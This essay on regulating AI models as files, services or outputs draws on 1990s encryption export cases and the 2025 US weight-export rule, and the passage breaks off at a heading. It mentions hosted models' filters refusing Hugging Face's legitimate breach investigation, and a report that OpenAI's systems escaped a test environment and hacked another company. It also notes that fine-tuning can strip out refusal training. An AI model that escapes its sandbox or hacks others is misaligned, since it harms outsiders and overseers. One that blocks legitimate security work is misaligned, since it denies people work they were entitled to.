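# Regulating AI models as artifacts or as services, and what each approach misses for safety

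## One model as a file, a service and a stream of outputs

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns from data how to produce text, images, code or actions. Artifact regulation treats the model as a file that people can hold, copy, publish, steal or export. Service regulation applies to companies that let others use a model while keeping it on their own servers. Output regulation applies to what a model produces, whoever runs it. One model can fall under all three at once, and it can also cause harm in ways that some of them don't cover.

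### Weights and inference

Most current models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of small calculating units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the network's answers, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The resulting file can be small. The larger of the two models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published in August 2025 has 116.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the file takes up about 65 gigabytes and the model runs on a single high-end graphics chip.

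Running a trained model is called inference. The software turns a user's request into numbers, passes them through the model's layers, and builds an answer one fragment at a time. This doesn't change the weights, so the file is the same even after the model has answered a million people. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

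Running a model from its published weights can take a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in its model card *Kimi K3*, and the only compatible machine on the card's Dell page is a data-centre server. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that publishing weights does not by itself let people use them, since somebody still has to supply the machines and the skill.

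Most people never use a bare model. They use a system, which is a model plus other software. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the distinction between the two unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture (the plan by which the layers connect), and that a system adds an interface for inputs and outputs and any other components.

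Regulators have already run into this distinction. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues observe that the data may have stayed embedded in the model throughout, where a remedy aimed at the service could not reach it.

### What a host can do, and what ends with the download

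A provider hosts a model when it runs the model for customers and keeps the weights to itself. Customers reach it through a website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive replies. Because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update its safeguards quickly or withdraw the model altogether. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists these controls among others.

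Providers use these powers on a large scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them. Over the same period, the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse material, most of them after software matched a file to known images. Under a policy in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic may also require some users with flagged accounts to upload official identification and a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. These figures show how far a host can intervene in its customers' affairs, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the policing works, because they count accounts rather than people and nobody can count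 the misuse that went unnoticed.

This control can also block legitimate customers. When Hugging Face, which runs the main public repository of AI models, investigated a break-in at its own systems in July 2026, it first sent the attack logs to hosted models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the team then ran an open-weight model (whose weights anyone can download) on its own machines, so none of the sensitive data left the company.

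Once someone downloads a model's weights, the provider loses nearly all of its powers over that copy. When OpenAI published weights of its own, it acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. A repository can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. A licence can forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes such terms as often hard to enforce. Its example is the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

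Hosting a model, however, does not guarantee control over how it is used. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) says that closed developers can "in theory" block malicious users. To do so in practice, the provider has to notice the misuse and act on it.

Developers also have options between fully open and fully closed release. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems instead of handing over the software. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) sets out six levels, from fully closed through hosted and API access to fully open. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argue that a single scale is misleading, because access depends on which part of the model a person gets, what they may do with it, and who they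 are. For example, an outside auditor might inspect weights that the public never sees.

Handing over the weights still matters more for law than any other step on the scale, because the developer cannot take it back. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights and also sells access to the same model through an API, so "artifact" and "service" are better understood as ways of supplying a model than as kinds of model.

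### Two kinds of safeguard, and two ways to make a new model from an old one

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights. They can remove dangerous material from the training data, as OpenAI did with hazardous biosecurity knowledge for its open-weight models, and they can train the model to refuse certain requests. Other safeguards run on the provider's servers, such as filters on requests and replies, monitoring, account bans and limits on the tools a model can use. Anyone who downloads the weights gets only the first kind, and OpenAI warned businesses that in some contexts they would have to rebuild the second kind themselves.

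Safeguards trained into a model are stored in its weights, so anyone who holds the weights can change them. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, and most of its uses are benign, such as a law firm training a model on contracts or a university adapting one to a minority language. But it can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Some providers sell fine-tuning through an API, which lets customers change how the model behaves without receiving the weights.

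In distillation, a developer trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The developer needs a large enough collection of the teacher's answers, but not its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot directly push the best models further, since it needs an existing teacher, but that it can speed the spread of advanced abilities, even from closed models.

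### Where the law can take hold

A duty on the weights might require a company to get a government licence before sending the file abroad. A duty on access might require the company to report on how it polices its customers. Anthropic already publishes such reports for parts of its Claude.ai service under the European Union's Digital Services Act. A duty on outputs might forbid anyone to make sexual images of a real person without that person's consent, whether they use a hosted model or a copy on a home computer.

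These duties differ in timing as much as in subject. A licence requirement applies before the model file is transferred and can do very little afterwards. A duty on access lasts as long as the service does. A duty on outputs can shape a product in advance if the threat of penalties is credible, but enforcement usually has to wait until somebody has seen the output and complained.

### Six risk pathways

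Suppose a company trains a model called Linnet, which is good at chemistry and very good at writing software. Linnet has at least six risk pathways, which are sequences of steps by which a model comes to cause harm. We can test any rule about AI models by asking which of the six it covers.

| Risk pathway | Does a file change hands? | Does the company supply a service? | Does an output reach someone? |
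|---|---|---|---|
| Harm during use inside the developer | No | No | Not as a reply to a customer, but an action by the model can affect outsiders |
| Misuse through a customer account | No | Yes | Yes, the customer who asked for it |
| Harmful output to an ordinary user | No | Yes | Yes, someone who meant no harm |
| Distillation by a rival | No | Yes | Yes, in bulk, and each output may be harmless |
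| Theft of the weights | Yes | No | Later, from the thief's copy |
| Modification after open release | Yes | No | Later, from the altered copy |

Linnet's developer uses it internally before it has any customers. Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). During that time, a rule triggered by publication, export or sale does not apply, even though the model may already be writing code and operating computers. The danger is real. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, reported for the Associated Press that in July 2026 OpenAI was investigating how its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research,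 said that governance of internal use "appears absent". That is no longer quite true, since *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists frameworks in California, New York and the European Union that ask developers for plans and reports on internal use.

Then the company opens an API, and a customer asks Linnet for help breaking into a hospital's network. The weights never leave the company, so an export control on the file has no effect. But the company can see the request, and a rule on the service can require it to check for such requests and act on them. This is hard because a hospital's own security staff might send almost the same request. Bengio and colleagues warn that monitoring users can get in the way of useful safety research and that some forms of misuse are difficult to detect.

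Another customer, a teenager, tells Linnet about feeling low and gets dangerous advice. Nobody intends harm, so the provider can't solve the problem by banning bad actors. A rule on outputs addresses this case most directly, but it has to say who answers for the output, which is awkward when one firm built the model and another built the app. In the AlienChat case in China, which Sun and colleagues discuss, a court convicted the developers of a chat application for producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components of the application had drawn the material out.

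A rival company also opens accounts, collects thousands of Linnet's answers and trains its own model on them. Each answer might be ordinary chemistry homework, so a regulator who examines outputs one at a time finds nothing wrong. Watching for exports of the weights doesn't help either, because no file leaves the provider. But the rival now has a new file with some of Linnet's abilities and whatever safeguards the rival chose to add. The provider is best placed to notice the copying, if it can tell a rival from an ordinary heavy customer.

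Thieves would prefer the original weights, and the owner may not notice the theft because the thief takes a copy and leaves the file in place. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, and they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because both thieves and victims have reasons to keep quiet. A duty to guard the weights addresses theft directly, while account bans and filters don't, because the thief runs Linnet on other machines and doesn't need an account.

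Finally, suppose the company publishes Linnet's weights. Other people fine-tune the model, merge it with others, compress it, build it into agents (software that uses a model to carry out tasks) and upload the results for others to alter. Toh and Jain argue that the safety tests on the original then reveal little about the modified versions, and that no mechanism exists for testing those versions before someone uses them. Regulators have one good opportunity to apply a rule on the artifact, before the release, because afterward they have to find the people who are altering and using copies.

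Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source software project Drupal, thinks this is mostly workable. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), he proposes that developers answer for testing and release, repositories for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what their systems may do, and users for deliberate misuse. But nobody is monitoring a user who removes Linnet's safeguards at home, and the authorities may find that user only after the damage is done. Buytaert accepts that with a dangerous enough model, the release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. He would let a government block the release on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, though he expected one in time.

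## Encryption export law of the 1990s and the exemption for cloud services

In the early 1990s, the United States regulated encryption programs as weapons to try to stop them from leaving the country, and three men who wanted to publish such programs sued the government. Officials later loosened those rules, and later still they decided that most cloud computing fell outside export control. Lawyers who argue about AI models still largely use the categories that came out of these two episodes.

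Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Programmers write encryption software as source code, in a language such as C that a trained person can read. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into object code, the string of 0s and 1s that a computer runs.

### The book and the disk

The Arms Export Control Act lets the president designate "defense articles" that need an export licence. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) noted that the State Department's list of these articles included tanks, body armour and radar, as well as software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information". The government wanted to keep reading foreign communications. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) quoted a senior State Department official who feared that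 the spread of cryptographic products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep vital information from the United States.

Prosecutors criminally investigated Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), for publishing encryption software on the internet. They dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether he had exported anything.

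In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code for several encryption algorithms. The department replied that he didn't. A week later he asked about a diskette containing the same source code, and the department classified the diskette as a defense article. Karn appealed twice within the department, lost both times, and sued.

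Karn also lost in court. Richey held that Congress had barred judges from reviewing what the executive branch designates as a defense article, so the court could not examine whether it was sensible to restrict export of the disk but not the book. On free speech, he held that the rule was "content-neutral", meaning that it did not target the ideas in the code, and that it passed the test the Supreme Court had set in a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. Karn's own request probably didn't help, because it described the software as being for people who wanted to build encryption into their applications, which sounds more like a tool than an essay. The government's lawyers argued that a disk made encryption easier and more reliable than a printed page did. That was true, but a foreign government could presumably have someone type in the code from the book.

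### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein had a better case for calling his program speech. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code, and in English instructions for programming a computer. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

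The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is hard to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd because anyone could build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to demonstrate this. The source code ran to fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything by itself because it left out the hash function.

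In December 1996, while Bernstein's suit was under way, President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. This placed them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The forerunner of today's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administered the regulations.

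The new rules were less military in character but in some ways just as strict. They exempted printed source code but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk or CD, and officials reserved the right to restrict printed pages that a machine could easily scan. Posting encryption code online counted as exporting it unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign access. Unlike other software, encryption software remained controlled even after it became publicly available.

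Judge Marilyn Patel, who heard Bernstein's case at trial, saw little reason to treat print and electronic media differently, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. She ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with her two to one. Judge Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a blueprint or recipe because it can directly control a machine. Fletcher thought this argument would apply to too much speech, since computers would soon obey spoken commands, and speech would not lose its protection because a computer could act on it.

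The licensing rules were therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. They also lacked the safeguards that might have made them constitutional. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a denial in court. Fletcher kept the holding narrow. She accepted that much software is not expressive and gave no opinion on object code.

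Judge T.G. Nelson dissented. He accepted that professors sometimes use source code to discuss ideas, but he thought most people who received encryption code wanted to encrypt things, and few of them could read it. He considered exporting the code more like conduct than speech.

The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught a course on computers and the law and wanted to put some encryption programs on his website. In 1997 Commerce officials told him that he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. The trial judge sided with the government because he considered encryption source code "inherently functional". The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, in which Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange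 ideas about programming. Martin wrote that a court should consider the code's function when it weighs the government's reasons for regulating, and that national security can outweigh speech. But the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way".

On January 14, 2000, the Commerce Department freed most publicly available encryption source code from export licensing. Martin noted, however, that most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence, subject to exceptions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces the change to a long struggle between the computer industry and the government. Karn let a court dismiss his case as moot and wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

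Bernstein's victory did not last as a precedent. According to his website, cr.yp.to, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before they could. Patel dismissed the suit in 2003 after the government repeatedly assured her that it was not prohibiting Bernstein's work. That left *Junger* as the leading case, according to *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). The courts had established that source code can be protected speech, but not that the government is barred from restricting its export.

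### What counts as an export

Three general rules in the EAR matter for AI models.

Under Section 734.7, the EAR generally stops applying to software and information once someone has published them by making them widely available. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces this exclusion to First Amendment values.

Another rule covers transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a citizen of India and not a US permanent resident, BIS treats this as an export to India, which the regulations call a "deemed export". The rule applies to technology and source code but not to object code, so it doesn't require a licence to give the same engineer a compiled program.

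A deemed export also requires a "release", meaning that the foreign person learns something about the technology. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having theoretical or potential access to it. For example, an engineer with a key to a filing cabinet has not received the technology inside until they open it.

These rules treat an export as the transfer of an object or knowledge. Cloud computing fit them poorly, because customers could now use a machine or a program without receiving an object or knowledge. BIS dealt with the problem in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering questions from particular companies.

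In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that a company renting out computing power over the internet was not providing a service subject to the EAR, because it was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The company didn't have to ask its customers' nationality either. However, an American provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain foreign missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that it will.

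The second opinion, from January 2011, considered whether a cloud provider makes a deemed export when a foreign administrator who maintains its servers may be able to see controlled technology that customers store there. BIS reasoned that it does not, because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that this misread the rule, which is meant to apply even when the person responsible has not exported anything in the ordinary sense. deButts (2014) noted in *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* that the exemption covered only customers' content, and that a provider might still need a licence before giving foreign staff other controlled software or technology.

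The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to the case of a hosted AI model. It concerned programs that customers used on the seller's server without downloading them. A foreign customer sent in data and got processed data back. BIS found no export of software as long as the server was in the United States, even if the program was restricted encryption software and the customer was a foreign government. It added that there "may be export of technology in this context" but did not explain when.

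Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a foreigner who uses Photoshop on an American server gets the same use out of it as one who installs it at home. This objection is fair if export control is meant to deny people the use of a product. It's weaker if the purpose is to keep the product itself from leaving the seller's control, because the seller can cut off a remote customer but not someone who has a copy.

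Advisory opinions give an industry only limited assurance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a law firm, stressed that the 2009 opinion was limited to the facts in the company's request. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), businesses still relied widely on all three opinions, and BIS had them on its website in June 2026, when the government took a different view of access to two of Anthropic's models. Mayer Brown also cited a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not clearly have that power already.

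### Applying the rules to weights

Suppose the government requires a licence to export the weights of Linnet, the imaginary model that is good at chemistry and writing software.

A model's weights are as easy to copy and send as any large file. If the developer emails them to a laboratory in Toronto, that is plainly an export, and the old rules work as intended.

Now suppose that the developer gives a copy to a foreign engineer in its Seattle office. Whether this is a deemed export depends on whether weights are more like source code or object code, and they aren't much like either. People don't write weights and can't read them as a programmer reads C. In that respect weights resemble object code, which would mean that the engineer could have them without a licence. But object code comes from source code that people wrote and understood, while Linnet has no readable version. Weights are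 probably better treated as technology in their own right. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes this view, noting that the weights and the model's architecture together make up the entire working model. On that view, giving them to the engineer is probably a deemed export.

If the developer publishes Linnet's weights, section 734.7 takes them outside the EAR, so legal control ends at the same moment as practical control. Oddly, the developer needed permission to send Linnet to one laboratory in Toronto but needs none to release it to every laboratory in the world.

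The government could close this gap as it did for encryption in 1996, by denying weights the exclusion and treating an internet posting as an export. The Ninth Circuit panel found that arrangement unconstitutional. A modern version with firm deadlines and access to the courts might fare better, and weights might not count as speech. But a rule covering open release would still have to survive a free-speech challenge, which a rule limited to private transfers would mostly avoid.

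Finally, the laboratory in Toronto could open an account and use Linnet through the API. It would send questions and receive answers, and the weights would stay in Seattle. Under the reasoning of 2014, the developer would not have exported any software. It also would not have released the weights, because the laboratory would never see them.

This comparison with ordinary cloud software is good but imperfect. The company in the 2009 opinion said it could not see what its customers were running, whereas an AI company can read its customers' requests. If it learns from them that a customer is working on a chemical weapon, the exception for knowing assistance would apply. Answers can also be more sensitive than edited photographs. If Linnet explained how to make a controlled device, that answer might itself be controlled technology, which is one way to read the unexplained caveat in the 2014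 opinion.

Distillation is another difficulty, because a customer who collects enough of Linnet's answers can train a rival model on them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with reverse engineering, in which someone laboriously reconstructs source code from object code. BIS doesn't treat the release of object code as a deemed export merely because it can be reverse engineered, so it would be odd to treat an API account as a release of the model merely because the model can be distilled. This seems right as a reading of the existing rules, but it's less comforting as policy, since the rival still ends up with a capable model.

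### How far the encryption analogy goes

The encryption controls look rather foolish in retrospect, and opponents of controls on weights have reason to cite them. The government was trying to contain code that foreigners could buy in a bookshop and type in. It also did not control all the components of encryption software, as Snuffle demonstrated. Weights already on the internet pose the same problem in a worse form, and under Martin's test the government would have to explain how restricting another copy does any good.

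The controls also harmed security. Fletcher observed that ordinary people relied on phones, email and online payments that were easy to intercept, and that encryption might restore some of their privacy. A similar argument applies to open-weight models. Hugging Face used one to investigate the break-in at its systems because the hosted models had refused to help. Licensing also affected research beyond the programs it covered. Fletcher found evidence that some cryptographers censored themselves for fear of harming their future license applications.

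The speech argument is harder to apply to model weights. Bernstein won on extensive evidence that cryptographers read source code and use it to communicate. Researchers do study weights, and a scientist might publish them so that others can check a result, but people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. The exemption for printed books would also be of little use. The larger model that OpenAI published in 2025 has 117 billion weights, which would fill about 23 million pages at 5,000 per page. Nelson's dissent fits weights better than it fitted Snuffle, because almost everyone who downloads a model wants to run it. A court could still find that publishing weights is expressive, but it would need a different argument from Fletcher's.

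Weights also give the recipient a wider range of abilities than encryption does. An encryption program lets its user keep secrets, which can help criminals and hostile armies, but this is a single ability and mainly a protective one. Someone who obtains Linnet's weights can use them to write software, plan a chemical synthesis and attempt many other tasks, and can retrain the model for more. The case for containing weights is stronger because they can do more damage.

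AI models may also be easier to contain than encryption software was. A competent cryptographer could reinvent Snuffle, but most organisations can't afford to develop a leading AI model. The largest open-weight models also need a data-centre server to run, whereas encryption ran on an ordinary personal computer. A government that can't recall released weights might therefore still restrict the hardware needed to run them.

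That last advantage is smaller than it looks, partly because some capable models run on a single high-end chip and partly because of the cloud exemption. A foreign group that has the weights but lacks the machines to run them can rent the machines. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its controls on advanced chips did not cover rented computing power and said it was concerned about China using this route. BIS had sound reasons in 2009 for exempting a company that merely rented out computers, but the exemption weakens one of the best arguments that weights are easier to contain than encryption was.

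### A secret result

In December 2026 cryptography became central to the argument again, because AI models had become good at breaking it. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

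The announcement followed a confusing week. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, urged organisations to move to the new standards faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day it joined other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the problem was while cryptocurrencies plunged. There were also reports that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their code-breaking research. The agency responded that it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

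Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries more openly. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding such attacks, because engineers were still choosing the next generation of standards. Publishing an attack on a candidate standard warns people not to adopt it, but publishing one on cryptography already in use could help criminals before everyone has switched. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving even their own systems until the first half of 2027.

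The companies were restricting a mathematical result rather than model weights or access to a model. A researcher who knew the result could explain it to someone else without sending any part of the model, and that person might then be able to use it without AI. Neither a licence requirement on the weights nor a rule on access to the model would have covered that conversation. Existing controls on encryption technology might cover some of the details, but publishing them would raise the exclusion in section 734.7 and the old constitutional problem.

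The government would face a harder constitutional problem in restricting a mathematical finding than in restricting weights, because a finding is much closer to ordinary scientific speech. Fletcher noted that the government can sometimes block publication on national security grounds, but only if it proves that the damage would be direct, immediate and irreparable. The government would have difficulty proving this in the same week that it told the public there was no immediate threat, although publishing a working method could be far more dangerous than announcing that one exists.

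Anthropic and OpenAI cited no statute, licence or order that required their silence. In a statement quoted by Caputo and colleagues, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, instead referred to commitments that AI companies had made in a White House accord. The companies also promised stronger safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards apply only to their own models. As the companies pointed out, there are research labs outside America, and anyone else with a capable enough model can look for the weaknesses, which are in the mathematics.

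## The United States control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule requiring companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of the most powerful closed AI models. Closed models are those whose developers keep the weights private. The rule was almost purely artifact regulation, because it covered the weights file but not customers' use of the model. The department never enforced the rule. On November 19, 2026, it repealed the licence requirement and began restricting the computing power that companies from China and some other countries rent abroad.

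The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included the requirement in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the document concerns advanced chips, which BIS wanted to ration country by country. BIS feared that powerful models would help foreign armies, intelligence services and hackers, and would let people without much expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It singled out the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce. A rival can often read about a model's architecture or work it out, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months.

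### Counting to 10^26

The Commerce Control List listed model weights under the code 4E091, which covered the "parameters" of any model whose training took 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. The E in the code marks an entry as technology, so BIS did not have to decide whether weights are more like source code or object code.

A technical note in the entry explained how to count training operations. For each piece of data, a simple network performs about two operations per parameter to produce an answer and about four more to calculate how to correct its weights. Training a network with N parameters on D pieces of data therefore takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. A model with a trillion parameters, all active in every calculation, would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion fragments of text. Fine-tuning counted towards the total,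 but collecting and preparing the data did not.

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do, since models trained with more of it tend to perform better. Compute is also a practical measure because developers budget it before training, so they know in advance whether they will need a licence. BIS chose 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored on servers around the world and foreign companies were making their own, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

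The amount of compute used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. One of BIS's examples of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a specialised model could well need far fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the control would have missed it. Training methods also improve, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable each year. BIS acknowledged that better measures might become available and promised to consider them.

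### Open models and their descendants

The control did not apply to published weights. In 1996 the government had denied encryption software the usual exclusion for published material, but BIS did not do the same for weights. It judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks. Small research groups used them to study safety, and small companies built products on them, including many of the best translation apps. BIS also knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and thought the best ones were weaker than the best closed models.

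The control also exempted the weights of any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. To apply this test, an exporter needed an estimate of how many training operations it would take, using the best published methods, to match the strongest open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. If the estimate was 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need no licence, even though it exceeded the original threshold. Exporters could rely on official guidance or ask BIS to classify their model.

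This was sensible, because nobody needs to steal a model when they can download a better one. But it meant that the threshold would rise whenever anyone, in any country, published a stronger model. If BIS had been enforcing the control when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, officials would have had to work out how much training it would take to match it, and some American models might no longer have been controlled.

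BIS also had to decide what to do about people who fine-tune published weights and keep the result private. It let them export the new weights freely unless the extra training was enormous. The control list set the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the number needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. In the example above, the limit would be 7.5 × 10^25. (The rule's introduction gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the control list is the part with legal force.)

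Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both numbers. If Linnet's developer had published its weights, someone could have downloaded them, trained away the model's refusals and sent the altered file to anyone the general export rules allowed, without a licence under 4E091. The limit would have applied only to a developer who gave a published model about a quarter of the training a new one needs. It was therefore a way to stop companies from passing off new models as old ones, but it did nothing to prevent the removal of safeguards.

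BIS addressed distillation in another technical note. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations used to train it. Suppose Linnet took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and a rival used 10^25 operations to train a student, a third of them on Linnet's answers. On its own, the student would be at a tenth of the threshold. Under the note, it would count as more than 2.1 × 10^26 operations, so the rival would need a licence to export it.

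That is a clever way to keep a copy under the same control as the original, but it wouldn't have prevented the copying. The rival could still buy Linnet's answers and train on them, since the licence requirement applied only when someone sent the student's weights elsewhere. The rival could also avoid the requirement by publishing the weights. Publishing just the collected answers might have been enough, because the note covered only unpublished data.

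### Who could have the weights

The licence requirement applied to every country, but BIS made a large exception for companies with headquarters in the United States and 18 favoured places, among them Canada, Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could receive controlled weights without a licence, at home or in most other countries, if they stored the weights securely. For companies from anywhere else, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. Its reason was that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's full abilities. The group would also find it easier to remove the safeguards and could pass copies on.

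So Linnet's developer could have sent the weights to a Canadian laboratory in Toronto if its security was good enough, but probably not to a Brazilian laboratory in São Paulo. The foreign engineer in the developer's Seattle office could also have had a copy, because BIS exempted permanent employees of companies from the favoured countries from the deemed-export requirement. The exemption implies that giving them the weights would otherwise have needed a licence.

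BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. If a company abroad trained a closed model above the threshold on chips that were subject to American export controls, those controls also applied to the resulting weights. Further training on other chips did not remove the controls. This would have covered many foreign models, since BIS found that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology, and it thought that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips. BIS might have struggled to enforce the claim, because a file that an Indian company sends to its office in Kenya is much harder to detect than a shipment of ten thousand chips.

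A gap remained for models trained by cloud companies. An American cloud company could train a large model for the US subsidiary of a foreign group and hand over the weights without exporting them, but the subsidiary could then send the file to its parent in minutes. BIS responded with a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters should investigate before proceeding. If the customer's parent was outside the favoured countries, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. It then had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A company that ignored the warning risked aiding and abetting a violation.

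BIS placed no new restrictions on access through an API because it wanted people everywhere to be able to use the best American models, and it thought that controlling where the weights were stored would allow this. Somebody in a country that could not receive Linnet's weights could therefore still open an account and ask Linnet for help with a cyberattack. BIS's choice is defensible, since the developer could close the account, but the control depended on the developer to deal with misuse by customers.

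### Guarding the file

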